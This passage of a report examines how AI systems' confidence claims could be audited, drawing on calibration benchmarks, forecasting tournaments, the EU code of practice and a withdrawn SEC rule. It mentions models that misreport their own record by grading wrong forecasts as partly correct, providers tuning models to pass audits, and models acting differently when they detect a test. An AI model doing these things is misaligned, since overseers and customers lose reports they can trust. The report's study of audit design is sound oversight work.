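Brundage and colleagues have not settled who should pay for audits. They list insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator as possible sources, and they wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often set the threshold for concern at 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees coming from one client, but they suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few companies to audit. A higher limit would weaken the safeguard, which is most needed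 in a market with so few clients.

Under the plan from Brundage and colleagues, a public oversight body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over pollution auditors, who misreported readings anyway. They also suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits. This resembles the rechecks in the Gujarat experiment and is probably more important than the power to withdraw accreditation. Licensed private regulators would need the same checks, because they would compete for clients and could win them by being lenient.

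Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. He describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a non-profit think tank, so its main work is developing auditing rather than selling audits. The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), it accepts free access to models from the leading developers but no cash. A developer could withdraw that access, but this gives it much less influence over AVERI than paying an auditor's fee would.

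The EU code lets a provider skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The terms are stronger after release, when a provider must give some independent evaluators free access, may not train on their tests without permission, and may not retaliate against those who follow the code's rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the public also gets summaries of providers' own risk reports.

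### Checks on confidence itself

*Confidential Guardian* (2025) deals with a firm that deliberately makes its model less confident about certain cases. A lender might do this to turn away applicants from one neighbourhood on the grounds that the model was too unsure to decide. The model would still rank the right answer first but give it a lower probability.

The proposed check compares confidence with accuracy on a reference set of cases and uses cryptography to keep the model secret. Suppose the model is right about 95% of the applicants from that neighbourhood but reports only 60% confidence. If these applicants make up 5% of the cases, this 35-point gap adds less than 2 points to the average calibration error. The largest gap in any confidence band would show the problem much more clearly, provided few other cases fall in the same band.

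The same calculation would also detect overconfidence, because it uses only the size of the gap, but it would not detect a provider that kept its forecasts calibrated but vague. The auditor would also need to choose the reference cases, because a provider that chose them could leave out the neighbourhood.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) proposes that developers correct a model's confidence scores, require evidence before using the corrected scores, and then look for remaining errors. It found that better scores did not always lead to better decisions. An audit of the coding agent should therefore also report how much the engineer gains or loses by following the agent's advice. The paper's method doesn't depend on who applies it, so a provider could use it to check its own product.

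### Calibration on very hard questions

Some outsiders already publish calibration figures. *Humanity's Last Exam*, from Scale Labs, is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the data company Scale AI created with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Each model gives an answer and a confidence level. The calibration error is a root mean square, so large gaps between confidence and accuracy count for more than small ones.

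The table shows the three highest scores in late November 2026. The last column gives the approximate error of an equally accurate model that always reported 100% confidence.

| Place | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

The models in second and third place were equally accurate, but the third was about as badly calibrated as if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. A customer who saw only the accuracy scores would miss this. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and gives no calibration error for a few of them, including Sonnet 5.5.

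These errors probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use, because Scale AI accepted questions only if several leading models of the time had failed them. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 80% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A test made up of those 200 would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

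The answer key has had errors too. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes an outside investigation in 2025, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a corrected version. Scale also keeps a secret set of questions to check whether models have learned the public ones, but it doesn't report results on that set.

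Scale is not a complete outsider, since it sells training data to AI developers and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

### Forecasts of events that have not happened

ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions about future events, so they can't have memorised the answers. The questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and from databases of information such as share prices and economic statistics. According to Epoch AI, Brier scores are converted to a scale on which perfect forecasts get 100% and uninformed guesses get 50%. The formula is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50%.

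In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on adjusting for differences in question difficulty. *The copier line*, a reanalysis of the data, notes that half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from 57 market questions and the other half from 521 database questions.

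Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports the complaint that, with repeated attempts, some AI system would eventually match the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has its own interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable.

ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price for its market questions, and *The copier line* found that none of the forecasters it examined reliably beat that price. A system can therefore score well on these questions by copying the price, but it can't do that for the engineer's coding task, which has no market price.

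Metaculus, a forecasting site, takes more care to prevent copying. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in early 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Each question was open to the bots for only 90 minutes, and they could not see the forecasts of the ten professionals who answered 99 of the same questions. A team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 1.25 points means giving the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did, and a gap of 20 points means giving it 18% less.

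These tournaments score overall accuracy and don't measure calibration separately. Their best entrants are also purpose-built systems that may combine several models, so the results are weak evidence about the assistant an ordinary customer uses.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested the ordinary consumer versions of four assistants. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, each assistant searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The Brier scores below add up the errors for all three outcomes, while the calibration error covers only the outcome to which each assistant gave the highest probability.

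| | Most likely result was right | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 6.8 points |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.471 | 9.7 points |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.473 | 11.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 11.6 points |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.469 | not reported |

Gemini had the best calibration and the worst Brier score, so a tester could make it look like the best or the worst of the four by publishing only one of these measures.

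All four assistants were underconfident, but the tournament's results may explain this more than the models do. Teams with about a 62% chance of winning, according to the market, won 78% of the time, so anyone who followed the market would have looked underconfident. The sample was also small. If the 104 predictions fell evenly into five confidence bands, even a perfectly calibrated assistant would typically show an error of about 8 points. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports the opposite bias on prediction markets, where leading models gave probabilities that were too high.

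Ding and colleagues also had the assistants mark their own forecasts after giving them the score. Gemini marked about 86% of its wrong predictions as wrong, while ChatGPT marked only about 36% of its own as wrong and labeled 55% "partially correct". A provider that let its model grade its own record could report far fewer errors than an outsider would find.

### An audit step by step

None of these tests checks whether a provider's income affects its model's confidence. The table describes an audit that would, and separates what researchers have already done or proposed from what is only inferred from the evidence.

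| Step | From existing work | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use secret questions or future events | ForecastBench and Metaculus use future events | |
| 2. Test the product as sold | Ding and colleagues used consumer versions; Brundage and colleagues want auditors to confirm that the tested and sold versions match | Buy access through ordinary accounts |
| 3. Log every confidence output and the exact request | | The whole step, because wording changes the figures |
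| 4. Run the same tasks with and without a commercial stake | Arghal and colleagues did this in a game | Do it with a commercial product |
| 5. Report a proper score beside calibration | Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score | |
| 6. Split results by subject and user group | Research on multicalibration | Also split them by what the provider earns |
| 7. Repeat after updates | Brundage and colleagues propose this | |
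| 8. Publish the result | The EU code limits delays | Register every audit in advance, so that a provider can't hide the bad ones |

A provider might object that its rivals would do better only because the auditor asked them differently. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, cites research in which comparisons of confidence changed with the method of measurement, even though the answers and their scores did not. The auditor should therefore fix the wording in advance and try several versions. The log should also include answers for which the product gave no confidence figure, because hedging words may be the only sign of confidence most customers see.

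Comparing runs with and without a stake is the hardest step, because an auditor can't stop a provider from earning income. With the provider's cooperation, the auditor could remove any commercial instructions from the system prompt (the hidden standing instructions that a model receives), or compare versions of the model from before and after the relevant training. The EU code already requires signatories to include the system prompt in their reports to the Commission's AI Office.

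An auditor can compare the confidence an AI system states in the same answer with and without a fee, even when nobody can say whether the answer was right. A business plan or a piece of legal advice may never have a clear outcome, but a fee should not change the chance that it is good. If the stated confidence rises when a fee is involved, the fee has affected it. If the two confidence figures for the same answer typically differ by 15 points by chance, about 200 answers would usually be enough to detect an average rise of 3 points.

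Comparing confidence alone would miss part of the problem. Most of the added overconfidence in Arghal and colleagues' mathematics test came from worse answers, which an auditor can find only by marking them. For open-ended work, the auditor could split a report into separate factual claims and have experts check a sample, using confidence bands as Choi and colleagues did. The auditor should also publish the share of answers that nobody could mark.

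The cost of an audit depends mostly on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. Detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy between two sets of tasks would take roughly 300 tasks in each. At $10 a task, the agent's fees would be $6,000. If an engineer spent an hour checking each result at $100 an hour, that would add $60,000. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 5,600 tasks in all and cost more than $600,000. Automated software tests could make the checking much cheaper.

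Few providers or auditors would take on a full audit after every update. A more realistic plan might be one every year, with a quick comparison of stated confidence after each major change. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold, which would stop a provider from advertising last year's result for a different model.

Most of these steps don't require access to trade secrets, since the auditor uses the product as a customer would. Only the hidden prompts and earlier versions of the model are sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine this material on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements. A cryptographic check like the one in *Confidential Guardian* could reveal even less, though it would have to be adapted for chatbots that state their confidence in words.

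A provider could also train its model to pass the audit. Secret questions and questions about future events prevent the model from learning the answers in advance, and Brundage and colleagues suggest planting marked data in a test to reveal later whether a model was trained on it. If a provider responds by improving its model's calibration on every kind of question, it has done what the audit was meant to encourage. A model that states its average success rate every time would have a poor Brier score.

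Improving calibration can take little work. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple statistical correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Exaggerating probabilities by about 13 percentage points worsens the score by the same amount. If an audit showed that a similar correction would work for a provider's product, the provider could no longer credibly claim ignorance as a reason for not applying it.

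A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. The EU code lists this ability among possible sources of risk. Mixing the auditor's tasks with real customers' work, with the customers' permission, would make the test harder to detect.

### Letting someone else state the probability

An AI provider could have another firm set the confidence figure, much as a betting exchange lets bettors set the odds. That firm would earn the same fee whether or not the customer used the answer. It would need a good way to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and asking a second model rarely helped in Choi and colleagues' tests.

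A simpler method would be for an auditing firm to correct the provider's forecasts using past results, as Foster and Hart describe, though this can't supply information that a vague forecast leaves out. The firm would also need access to the outcomes of customers' private tasks. If the provider chose and paid the firm, the firm would have the same reason to please it as a credit rating agency has to please a bond issuer.

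### Disclosure and the SEC's withdrawn rule

Disclosure would be cheaper than an audit. A provider could be required to publish how often the predictions it made with 90% confidence were right, who tested them and on what kind of task. This would help large customers who know how to use the figures. It may help individuals less, since Li and colleagues found that people told about an AI's overconfidence noticed it more often but did not get significantly better results.

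In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics, including AI, in their dealings with investors. The rule would have required firms to look for conflicts in which the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', and to eliminate those conflicts or neutralise their effect. Disclosing the conflicts to investors would not have been enough.

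The SEC's proposed rule would have applied to an investment app that nudged its users to trade too often, but not to a coding agent. Critics said the rule's definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it did not intend to issue final rules.

Under such a rule, a regulator would not have to collect thousands of outcomes to prove that a probability was wrong, but it would still have to decide whether a firm had neutralised a conflict. For an AI system that states probabilities, one way to check would be to compare its answers to the same questions with and without the stake. The SEC's proposal left the testing to the firms.

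### Making wrong probabilities expensive

An AI provider could let customers bet against its stated confidence. Suppose the coding agent charges $10 and claims a 90% chance of success, and the provider lets the engineer bet on failure at the matching decimal odds of 10. If the true chance of success is 90%, she breaks even on average. If it is 70%, she makes an average profit of $2 per dollar staked, so on a $5 bet the provider would lose, on average, as much as its whole fee.

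Such an offer would create new problems. The provider could protect itself by understating its confidence, as a bookmaker shortens its odds, although a lower figure would also drive away some customers. The engineer could bet on failure and then give the agent poor instructions. The provider might also restrict customers who bet well, as bookmakers do.

Legal liability for a single wrong forecast wouldn't work well, because one in ten tasks with well-calibrated 90% forecasts should fail. Liability is better suited to published accuracy claims, since a regulator can compare those with the evidence behind them, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Workado. Insurance might combine compensation for failed tasks with checks on accuracy claims. An insurer that covered the cost of failed tasks would lose money if it believed inflated figures, so it would have good reason to pay for an accurate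 audit.

### What regulators and large buyers can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

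The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The provider would then choose neither its auditor nor the terms of access. This is closer to the successful arrangement in Gujarat than anything in the code of practice. But the Commission may order such an evaluation only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. An agent that overstates its chances of success by 10 percentage points would probably not justify an evaluation unless the exaggeration caused much wider harm.

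Large customers could require calibration audits without waiting for a new law. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy advanced AI systems, and a government department or a bank could add a calibration test to its own contract. It could choose and pay the auditor, test the system on its own tasks and find out which ones succeeded. It would also have no reason to want a flattering result, because it would suffer the consequences of every task it wrongly delegated.
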